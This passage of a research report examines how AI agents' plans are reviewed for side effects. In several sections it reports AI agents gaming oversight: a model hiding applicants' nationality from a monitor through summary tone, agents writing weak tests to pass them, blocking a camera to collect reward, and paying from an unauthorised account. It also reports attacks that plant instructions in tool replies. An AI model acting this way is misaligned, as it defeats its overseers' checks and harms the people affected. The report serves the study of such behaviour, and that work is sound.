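With one human in danger, the robot saved them every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs, both in only 9%, and neither in about 42%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the results to noise, to which human moved first and to whether the robot had time to reach both. But if the robot can reach only one of them, an accurate simulation will show that without determining which one to save. A robot that keeps recalculating could even hesitate between two people in almost equal danger and reach neither.

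The scoring raises the same problem of numbers as the two delivery routes. Winfield's team suggested 0 for a safe person, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. A robot that added these scores across people would let one person fall (10) to spare three others a collision (12).

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the system on a five-by-five grid and put humans before robots, so an action that was worse for humans always ranked lower, however good it was for the robot. They then proved by computer that if the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human never fell. They had not expected the proof to hold for both humans. It did because whenever both were in danger, the hole lay between the robot and the second human, so the robot had no safe path to the second human and never had to choose between them.

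In the delivery example, suppose the chain can afford quieter equipment for only one of two equally noisy streets. Better noise forecasts won't help it choose between them, so the review gate needs a tie-break, such as choosing the street with more young children, and a rule against reopening the choice every night.

### Bounding harm under several theories

The 2% risk to the cottages is itself an average over different ideas about the lane:

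| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| The ground absorbs the vibration | 70% | 0.8% |
| Wet clay carries it to the cottages | 25% | 4% |
| The walls are already cracked | 5% | 8.8% |

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gate that evaluates each theory separately. The paper compares this to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, a vote can approve a dangerous action. Always following the most worried member is safe but may block every action, so the gate uses the judgment of the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

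The probability of each theory after seeing the data is called its posterior. The gate ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. Call this set I^α. The main bound, in slightly simpler notation, is:

$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\tau \in I^{\alpha}} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)$$

H = 1 means that harm occurs, x is the situation and the proposed action, D is the data so far, and τ* is the true theory. The left side is the real risk, which nobody knows. The right side is the highest risk under any plausible theory, and the gate rejects the action if that exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1%, the result for the lane depends on α:

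| α | Theories kept | Bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | The first | 0.8% | Run |
| 0.1 | The first two | 4% | Reject |
| 0.04 | All three | 8.8% | Reject |

With probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, as long as α is smaller than δ times the true theory's probability before any data arrived. If the true theory had a starting probability of one in a thousand and the chain wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005. The gate then has to check some very unlikely theories, and one of them may well predict disaster.

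A simpler version uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior and risk, which here is the wet-clay theory. Given enough data, the risk under that theory is at least as high as the real risk. But this version assumes independent observations from an unchanging source, which may not hold for an agent because its choices affect what it observes. Bengio and colleagues don't say how much data is enough in general.

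Both versions need the true theory to be among the candidates. If the real danger is an old mine tunnel under the lane and no candidate theory includes one, the bound can be wrong.

The test for these gates was a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options. Higher rewards are better, but a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion, much as a firm's pursuit of profit can conflict with safety. With α near 1, the gate rarely rejected anything and the game often exploded. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything and the agent earned little. With α in between, the gate did about as well as one that used the plain average over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse, even though the plain average is much easier to calculate.

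The game also showed that limiting the risk of each action can still leave a high total risk. Even a gate given the true theory often let the game explode when it allowed a 10% risk per action. Over twenty-five such actions, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. Likewise, if the supermarket's agent runs 100 plans, each with an independent 1% chance of serious harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one causes it. The gate therefore needs a limit on total risk for the year as well as a limit for each plan.

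### The Scientist AI proposal

Calculating these posteriors for a real street would need a very capable forecaster, which might have goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. It would estimate the probability that another AI's action leads to harm, and the gate would reject the action if that probability exceeded a limit.

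In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to explain a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for what happens after people use its predictions. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and they argue that training is unlikely to produce this pattern by accident. They prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is small if such predictors start out rare among those with similar accuracy and training doesn't make them much more common. Most of their argument is about why these conditions should hold, and nobody has yet confirmed them on a full-scale system.

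Their gate compares the predicted harm of answering with the predicted harm of abstaining. It measures the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about 17 times as much as a rise from 40% to 41%. If the chain used the same scale for its plans, the same increase in risk would be easier to approve on a road that is already dangerous. Comparing with abstention also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which they acknowledge isn't always true.

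The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and most of the missed harms in this report's example would be of that kind. It also leaves designers to define harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative question and leave open.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) notes that the checker must be as intelligent as the system it checks. This raises an objection to the whole arrangement, because if a trustworthy AI of that kind exists at similar cost, there seems to be no reason to use the untrusted one. One possible answer is that a firm already depends on an agent it can't replace. But the objection is a good reason to ask the forecaster for a better plan as well as a verdict.

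### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want a quantitative guarantee before a powerful AI acts. They require three components:

| Component | Purpose | For the deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what the AI's output would do | A model of the road, the lorries and the residents |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | At most 55 dB outside homes and a 1% chance that anyone loses a home |
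| Verifier | Proves that the plan meets the specification in the model, or bounds the chance that it doesn't | A calculation that covers every case in the model |

The Bayesian gate fits this scheme, with the set of theories as its world model and the bound as its verifier. A typical review by language models falls well short of the scheme. Dalrymple and colleagues rank each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. They put a black-box simulator at level 1 of 5 for world models, rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets at level 2 of 7 for specifications, and informal testing at level 1 of 10 for verifiers. They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

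They argue that the extra work is justified because people already do it for other dangerous technologies. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Streets full of people are harder to model than bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can allow a range of behaviour and the verifier can check all of it. For example, the chain could require the plan to be acceptable with every window open, rather than predict who opens one in July. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit.

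That is a fair reply, but the guarantee still depends on the model being right. If the model has at most a 1% chance of being wrong each week, they would put the chance that a proven plan stays safe for a year at no less than 0.99⁵², or 59%. The model must also include every effect relevant to the specification, which is hard to achieve, and a specification that covers only noise can't protect the cottages from vibration. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through the observations, the evaluation or the way the system carries out an action.

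*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a later paper, addresses part of the gap. It argues that agents should learn models that software can check formally, and that these models should improve as the agents work. The paper proposes this as a research direction and does not offer a finished method.

For now, a chain can use proof when checking a limit takes only simple arithmetic. Ordinary code can prove that no driver's planned shift exceeds nine hours and that no more than 24 lorries are due to pass the homes, though it can't prove that the residents will sleep.

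### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose also that the review catches 80% of the harmful plans and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful plans | Harmless plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or about 14%, because harmless plans outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Accuracy is again a poor guide, since the review scores 94.9% and approving every plan would score 99%.

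Fewer false alarms help the approvers more than higher recall does:

| Change | Harmful plans caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| False alarm rate falls to 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| Screening first removes 8,000 harmless plans | 80 | 95 | 46% |
| A second, independent review checks every flag | 64 | 25 | 72% |

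The most tempting option, in the last row, misses 16 of the harmful plans that the first review caught. It also assumes that the two reviews make independent errors, but two language models' errors are often correlated.

If the gate escalates every flag to a person who spends ten minutes on each, the 575 flags take 96 hours. About six in seven turn out to be harmless. An approver who learns this has a reason to read faster and may end up approving almost everything, a problem known as approval fatigue. If the approver approves 30% of the harmful plans, the system catches 56 of them instead of 80, even though the chain has paid for 96 hours of work.

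Approvers' attention will fade faster at some firms than at others, so the chain should measure it. It can mix old plans with known harms into the queue and count how many the approver stops. It can also keep the queue short by escalating only severe or irreversible harms and sending the rest straight back to the agent. Each request should put the harm first ("450 households above the noise limit") so the approver doesn't have to find it in a timetable.

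### Published error rates

Developers who publish figures for their own pre-execution reviewers often report high accuracy. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a gate that can allow a software command, warn about it, block it or ask for review. The gate reached the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test cases Yang had put together, but the right risk level in only 73.7%. It scored 96.7% on 630 further cases, but Yang had updated the rules by then and doesn't claim this was a test on unseen cases.

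Regardless of those scores, it is good that the design defaults to a verdict of review when the software fails or the language model that judges unclear cases is unavailable. A gate that approved by default would give the least protection when something had gone wrong.

Tests by outsiders tend to be less flattering, as with the earlier guardrail SafePred. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, used harmless requests that an agent could complete safely, in settings where a convenient shortcut would do damage, such as overwriting somebody's file. The best guardrail judged 79.9% of 324 single actions correctly. They then ran 45 whole tasks:

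| | Completed safely | Completed with a safety breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 62.2% (28 tasks) | 37.8% (17 tasks) |
| Agent with the best guardrail | 62.2% (28 tasks) | 33.3% (15 tasks) |

The guardrail prevented two of the 17 unsafe completions, but neither task was then completed safely. The sample is small, but a reviewer that judges single actions correctly four times in five made little difference to whole tasks. None of these figures measures harm to bystanders.

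### Sending the plan back

A gate that can only run or stop a plan leaves much of what the reviewers found unused. The main-road plan passed the combined rule with a net score of +100, so such a gate would have run it unchanged. Suppose quieter equipment costs £2,000 a week and halves the harm. The benefit falls to 778 points and the harm to 450, so the net score rises to +328.

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested plan revision on agents under attack. In most of the tests, an attacker had hidden a malicious instruction in the user's request or in a tool's reply. Before each action, a guardrail read the task, the history and the plan, and chose one of three responses. "Proceed" let the action run, "refuse" ended the task, and "update" gave the agent written feedback and asked for a new plan. The guardrail then checked the new plan,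 for up to three rounds. If it still hadn't approved a plan, the run ended without the action.

They trained the guardrail on 5,288 recorded runs with feedback from a larger model. The averages cover four agents and both places where the attacker could hide the instruction:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 74.5% | 28.5% |
| Three responses, before the guardrail's training | 5.5% | 26.4% |
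| Three responses, after training | 10.4% | 68.6% |

Training made the guardrail much better at preserving the legitimate task, but it also let nearly twice as many attacks succeed. The untrained guardrail was safer mainly because it refused more often. The better choice depends on the harm an attack could do, so a chain might accept the trained version for delivery times but prefer the untrained one for deleting records.

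Revision rarely took many rounds. Of 1,885 requests for an update, 93.4% ended in approval or refusal after one new plan, and only 2.5% reached the limit.

These attacks are easier to repair than many side effects. An agent can ignore a planted instruction and still do its job, but the deliveries themselves make the noise, so the agent has to find another way to save money. The feedback therefore needs to be specific, as the November 2026 study of binding forecasts also suggested. The agent can work out how much has to change from "57 dB in the side streets between midnight and 4 a.m., limit 55", but not from "unacceptable noise".

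Some repairs can come from a fixed list. AgentTrust has 37 rules that propose safer commands, including one that replaces a command that would let every user of a computer change a file. A chain could keep a similar list for its lorries, with options such as a later start, a different road or fewer deliveries. The revised plan has to go back through the review, because a 5 a.m. start may suit the residents but put the lorries outside a school at half past eight.

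## Guard against plans selected to pass

Each time a revised plan goes back through review, the reviewer has another chance to approve it by mistake, and the revisions stop once that happens. A similar problem arises if the agent drafts a hundred plans and the chain runs the one with the best report. A reviewer who is accurate on typical plans can therefore be badly wrong about the plan the chain carries out.

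### The lowest estimate out of a hundred

Suppose the agent drafts 100 timetables, a reviewer estimates the harm from each, and the chain picks the one with the lowest estimate. Each estimate is the true harm plus an error that averages zero and doesn't depend on the harm. Harm and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean. That puts the lowest estimate about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 below average. To find how much of this is real, let x be the estimate and H the true harm, both measured from their averages:

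$$E[H \mid x] = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, x$$

The σ² terms are the variances of the harm and the error. Both are 1 here, so the fraction is one half. The chosen plan's true harm is about 1.8 below average, and the reviewer has understated it by about 1.8.

For the lorries, suppose the average plan disturbs 100 households and one unit is 20 households:

| Plans drafted | Estimate for the chosen plan | Households it really disturbs, on average |
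|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 56 | 78 |
| 100 | 29 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 54 |

The chosen plan is still better than average, and drafting more plans improves it, so the reviewer is useful for comparing plans. But a gate that compares the estimate with a fixed limit can pass plans that exceed the limit. If the limit is 50 households, the plan chosen from 100 nearly always passes, but more than 80% of the time it actually disturbs more than 50.

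A reviewer who knows both variances can correct for this by moving each estimate halfway back to the average, so an estimate of 29 becomes 65. A plan's expected harm would then fall to 50 only if its estimate were 0. Reducing the errors helps more than any correction. If they were half as large, the chosen plan would have an estimate of 44 and actually disturb 55. Either way, the chain needs a record of past forecasts and results to measure the errors.

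### When the chosen plan is no better than average

The reassuring part of this result depends on the bell curve. Suppose one plan in a hundred sends lorries past homes that are missing from the reviewer's map, so the reviewer's estimate of its side effects is far too low. There is a 63% chance that a set of 100 plans includes at least one like this, and such a plan will probably have the lowest estimate. The chain then chooses it because homes are missing from the map, which has almost nothing to do with how the plan compares with the others.

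A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors in estimating harm are heavy-tailed and the true harm is not, drafting more plans can eventually bring the chosen plan's expected harm back up towards the average.

The chosen plan can be worse than average if the reviewer's largest errors occur on the most harmful plans. For example, if the missing homes are a new, densely built estate, a route through it could disturb 300 households while the forecast shows none.

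These are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The bell-curve example is regressional and the hole in the map is extremal. A causal case would be a chain that reduces complaints by closing its complaints line. In the adversarial variant, an agent's own goals lead it to exploit the measure. This is the most serious case for a reviewer because the errors no longer arise by chance.

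Heath also cites research by Gao and colleagues on training language models with a learned model of human preferences. As training continued, performance on the real objective rose and then declined. A developer who watched only the preference model's score would not have seen the decline.

### Chance, revision and training

In the example of the 100 timetables, the agent never sees the reviewer's estimates. One plan gets the most favorable error by chance, so a second reviewer with independent errors would give an accurate estimate on average.

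Revision until approval gives the agent more to work with. Suppose the reviewer misses 20% of harmful plans, each revision leaves the harm unchanged, and the reviewer's errors are independent each time. The chance that the plan has passed is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ after n submissions:

| Submissions | Chance that the harmful plan has passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

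A reviewer with 80% recall on single plans stops only 11% of harmful plans if the agent may try ten times. The share that gets through may be lower in practice, since many revisions do reduce the harm and a reviewer who spots a problem once will often spot it again. But the household agent that proposed pouring water beside a live power strip passed review on its second attempt, with the strip still live.

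Training has the most lasting effect. If a developer rewards the agent for plans that pass, the agent becomes more likely to produce whatever the reviewer approves, including plans that pass because of a reviewer's error. The same error can then affect every later plan. A developer might do this unintentionally, for example by training the agent's next version on approved plans.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. In one experiment, a language model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash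 flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the agent hardly ever triggered the monitor, but its decisions still depended on nationality. The agent conveyed nationality through the tone of its summary. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

The experiment shows that an agent can have a clean monitoring record and still do what the monitor is meant to prevent. It is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

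### Side effects from feedback alone

An agent can also drift towards harmful plans without any training, because it reads the results of its earlier actions and adjusts. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls this in-context reward hacking. It occurs when a score R for the stated goal and a measure S of harmful side effects are both higher at the end of a run than at the start:

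$$R(w_0) < R(w_n) \quad \text{and} \quad S(w_0) < S(w_n)$$

Here w₀ is the state of the world at the start and w_n is its state after n rounds of feedback. The definition doesn't require that pursuing R caused the rise in S, so the experiments have to show that it did.

The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, which are now several generations old. In one, GPT-4 wrote posts about 100 news stories and received feedback after each attempt on whether the new post was more engaging than the last. Over about ten rounds, the posts became more engaging and more toxic. Telling the model to avoid toxicity reduced the effect but did not remove it. Among three Claude 3 models, the larger ones produced bigger increases in both engagement and toxicity.

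Another experiment used simulated tools that sometimes returned errors. In one run, an agent trying to pay somebody found too little money in the account, so it looked for another account and paid from that without permission. Across the tests, agents recovered from errors and completed more tasks, but they also broke more serious constraints as the errors accumulated. A language model judged how serious the breaches were, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

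Pan notes that similar feedback loops later led to misbehaviour in commercial systems, including Grok and Codex. In this year's Backdrop tests, current models also caused more irreversible effects when disturbances interrupted their work. But unclear tool errors were only one of the four kinds of disturbance, so the results don't isolate the effect of feedback.

An agent treats a rejection from the gate as another obstacle, much like an error from a payment tool. This need not make the agent less safe if the gate also checks its next attempt, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' office tests. By contrast, nothing stopped Pan's agents from trying a worse action after an error. Pan recommends testing agents with more rounds of feedback, more kinds of feedback loop and unusual events. For an impact review, that means testing both the agent's first plan and what it proposes after its third rejection.

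### Plans that only look safe

Selection can also favour plans whose side effects the forecast doesn't show. Suppose the chain has sound meters on the main road, and its forecaster predicts their readings. If the chain picks the plan with the lowest predicted readings, it may well get one that sends the lorries down a lane with no meters. The forecast would be accurate, because the readings would be low, but the lorries would still keep the lane's residents awake.

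*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem through a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of locks, sensors and other machinery. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a proposed sequence of actions. People judge the forecast video, and the system searches for actions whose video looks good to them.

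Some of those actions might protect the diamond, but others might replace it with a fake or interfere with the camera, and the video would look the same. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must have computed somewhere that the diamond would be gone, and the problem is to extract that information.

The obvious approach is to train an extra part of the system, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. Two very different reporters would give the same answers in all those situations:

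- A **direct translator** converts the predictor's internal information into human terms. It would report that the diamond is gone even if the video looks fine.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. It would report that the diamond is safe whenever a person would be fooled.

Nothing in the training data favours the direct translator. If the labellers make mistakes, the data favour the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

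Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. These were the main early rounds:

| Proposal | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on situations that people find easy to judge | A human simulator gets those right too |
| Have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and supply the true answers | The reporter simulates a very careful person, who would still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands |
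| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | Teaching people everything the predictor has learned may take far more computing power than training the predictor did |
| Search for the model of the world that would let people predict best, and have them adopt it | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people can't use it to answer the question |

The Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, then offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*, but it had a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals.

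One family of proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer for every situation that looks the same. But a reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random among the possibilities consistent with the video. Another family would penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes only slightly. That fails if the predictor stores facts as sentences, because adding "not" to a sentence is a small edit that greatly changes its meaning.

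Several people suggested training many reporters and trusting those that agree. This can't help if all the reporters are human simulators. The same objection applies to a panel of reviewers, however large, if they all rely on the predicted meter readings.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however capable AI becomes, so one conceivable counterexample is enough to reject a proposal in this game. Their results don't show that the simple methods would fail for a scheduling agent, and the chain should probably use some of them, such as adding meters. Even a modest system is a concern, though, because selection favours plans for which the meters and the facts disagree.

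The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later proposal, which starts with why the diamond normally appears safe: the camera picks up light from an object that stays put. The next step is to check whether the diamond appears safe for the same reason under each new plan. Similarly, the meter readings on the main road might normally be low because few lorries are running. If a forecast shows low readings with 120 lorries running, somebody should find out why, even if every reading is within the limit.

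### Honest and complete descriptions

Reviewers usually judge a written description of the plan, so the review also depends on the description being honest and complete. Drexler addresses this in his open agency proposal by pointing out that whoever carries out the plan has to be able to turn the description into actions, and that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection."

Rejecting unclear plans makes the planner responsible for clarity. The reviewer can reject a confusing plan without finding a harm in it. A chain could require every plan to list its routes, times and expected effects, and return any plan with a blank entry.

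The rule works less well against omissions. Language models write clear prose easily, and a clear account can leave out the one fact that matters. A reviewer who has only the document may not notice the omission, as Farrag's tests showed. Rejecting poor explanations also selects for plans with the most convincing explanations.

Part of the solution is for the software that moves the deliveries to make only the changes on the list the reviewers read. Any change left off the list then doesn't happen. The list can still omit the consequences of the listed changes, so reviewers also need their own map of what those changes affect.

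### Approving each step without rewarding the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind address the training problem by changing what the agent learns from. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It targets hacks that take several steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it.

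An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the reward for that step plus the rewards it expects later. In slightly simpler notation:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)$$

Here γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Under MONA, training takes no account of later rewards. The agent learns to maximise only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to look ahead, but must not base the judgment on what actually happens after the action.

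Suppose an agent first decides where to put the sound meters and then writes a timetable that the meters will test. Ordinary training rewards it for putting the meters where they will make any timetable look good. Under MONA, the reward for the first step depends only on the overseer's opinion of the meter positions, so the agent gains nothing later from choosing bad ones.

One of the experiments closely resembles this case. A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, and its code scored well on them but badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on the researchers' tests. In the loan experiment, the MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality. In a third experiment, the Camera Dropbox gridworld,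 an agent with ordinary training blocked a camera to collect a reward twice, and the MONA agent did not.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the overseer had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and based its approval on the result. The agent soon learned to pass the nationality to that copy. A chain can use a simulation to decide whether a plan runs, but also training the agent on the simulated results may bring back the multi-step hacks that MONA removes.

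MONA has three other limits that matter for an impact review. It does not prevent hacks that take a single step, and a whole timetable submitted at once is a single step. The agent also still has an incentive to make each action look good to the overseer. Finally, Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough to evaluate accurately, but an overseer who looks at one lorry at a time can miss the effect of 120, so the overseer has to judge each step as part of the whole plan.

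MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, like AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled expert Go players before it proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback too serious for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring for them instead.

And the overseer has to be good. In the main Camera Dropbox test, the approval came from a calculation that already contained the right behaviour, which no reviewer of a real plan has. Heath replaced it with approval that a program had learned from examples:

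| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released. The third comes from a small pilot with 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training. It avoided hacking mainly because it failed at the task, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether learned approval would stay safe in an agent that could do the task.

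### Fresh reviewers, resubmission limits and hidden tests

A firm that uses a commercial agent usually can't change the agent's training, but it can control how the agent's plans reach the reviewers.

**A fresh reviewer** sees only the chosen plan and has no part in choosing it. In the example with 100 timetables, the first reviewer estimated 29 households, while a second reviewer with independent errors would estimate 65 on average, which is correct. If the two reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.4, the second estimate would average about 50, and the plan would meet a limit of 50 about half the time. Hossain and colleagues found a similar correlation between leading models from different companies, so a second model may correct only part of the error. A person with a different map would be a better choice. The chain also has to accept the fresh reviewer's answer, because if it keeps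 trying plans until both reviewers approve, it selects for both reviewers' errors.

**A limit on resubmissions** keeps the agent from resubmitting until a plan passes by chance. With a limit of three submissions, the harmful plan in the earlier table passes 49% of the time instead of 89%. The limit should apply to the whole task, because otherwise each revision would restart the count. After the last attempt, the plan should go to a person with all earlier versions and objections. A strict limit would prevent some honest repairs, but probably not many, since one new plan was usually enough to settle the matter in Sun and colleagues' tests.

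**Hidden test plans** show whether selection has made the reviewer less reliable. The chain keeps a set of plans whose effects it has already measured and never uses them to train the agent or adjust the reviewer. Farquhar and colleagues similarly held back programming tests, which revealed that high-scoring code was poor.

The set should include both typical plans and plans that the agent selected or revised to pass. If the reviewer's estimates are right on average for the typical plans but 35 households too low for the selected ones, the chain has measured the selection effect and can lower its limit to allow for it. Old plans will soon not be enough, because the agent and its plans change, so the chain can add to the set by picking some approved plans at random and measuring their effects closely once they run. If ten of 50 such plans turn out to be harmful, the estimated share of approved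 plans that are harmful is 20%, give or take 11 percentage points.

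## Prepare for effects that nobody foresaw

When the chain closely measures the effects of an approved plan, it will sometimes find one that no reviewer reported. Someone outside the review may have already known about it, the reviewers may have had the facts but not connected them, or nobody may have known enough to predict it. The chain needs to find out which, because the remedies differ.

| Case | Example from the night deliveries | What would have helped |
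|---|---|---|
| Known elsewhere | The water company knows that an old pipe under the road breaks easily | Asking more people |
| Not worked out | The depot gate can pass 25 lorries an hour, and the timetable sends 30 | A reviewer with time to compare the two numbers |
| Beyond current knowledge | A new kind of motor gives off a tone that keeps some people awake, and nobody has ever studied it | Nothing beforehand; afterwards, noticing early and being able to stop |

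Audits of past impact statements found few unanticipated impacts, but many of the projects were familiar types. Two histories of something new are a harder test of whether people can foresee effects.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists at General Motors turned them into an industrial product in the 1930s, according to *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020). Earlier refrigerants could cause fires, explosions or poisoning if they leaked. CFCs don't burn, aren't toxic and react with almost nothing, so they would have passed a safety review at the time.

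Their stability turned out to be the problem. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, and CFCs damage it in four steps:

1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs, so they accumulate.
2. They drift up to about 25 or 30 kilometres, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and destroys it.
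4. The resulting compound meets a loose oxygen atom and releases the chlorine, which attacks more ozone.

One chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules in this way, as Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, explained.

Almost nobody was looking for such an effect. The British scientist James Lovelock invented a detector sensitive enough to find CFCs in remote air, and on a voyage towards Antarctica in 1971 he found them all along the route. He wanted to use them to trace how air moves between the hemispheres. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* recounts that he wrote in his 1973 paper that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

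Sherwood Rowland, a chemist in California, doubted that the compounds would stay inert forever. Neither he nor his colleague Mario Molina had a background in atmospheric chemistry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*. But they worked out the danger in about four months and submitted their paper in January 1974. Schummer notes that others had already published all the data the two needed.

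The same effect therefore belongs to different cases at different dates. In the 1930s it was almost certainly beyond current knowledge. By late 1973 a reviewer could have worked it out. A spray-can manufacturer who hadn't read the paper by 1975 lacked knowledge that existed elsewhere. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* puts all the years before 1974 under "ignorance", its term for situations in which the impacts are unknown. That label fits the 1930s but is a little too lenient for the final months, when the data were in print. The delay was harmful because yearly production of the two main CFCs had grown from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974.

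Even the correct prediction missed the collapse of ozone over Antarctica every spring, which British scientists reported in 1985 from their station at Halley Bay. The October average there was between 300 and 320 units in the 1960s and below 200 in 1984. Rowland called the collapse "the greatest surprise" of the story. Chemists later traced it to reactions that the earlier models had left out, which take place on the surface of cloud particles that form in the polar winter.

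### Cane toads

In 1935 Queensland's sugar researchers imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released roughly 2,400 of their young. They wanted the toads to eat beetles whose grubs were destroying sugar cane. Growers in Puerto Rico credited the same toad with controlling their own beetles.

The toads did little to the Australian beetles. The grubs live underground and the adults feed in trees, so a toad on the ground seldom meets either. The researchers had studied the beetles for years and could have predicted this.

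They could also have predicted much of the harm. The toad's skin glands produce a strong poison, which chemists had described more than twenty years earlier. Australia has no native toads, so its predators had never had to cope with that poison. Large lizards, snakes and quolls (cat-sized marsupials) died after attacking toads, and some populations collapsed. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned soon after the release that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. The federal government restricted further releases for a time, then let them resume in 1936.

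Another effect was probably impossible to foresee. The toads at the front of the invasion evolved longer legs, and by the time biologists reported this in 2006, the front was advancing about five times as fast as at first. A reviewer who predicted a steady spread in 1935 would have been right for some decades, but would then have badly underestimated the toads' speed.

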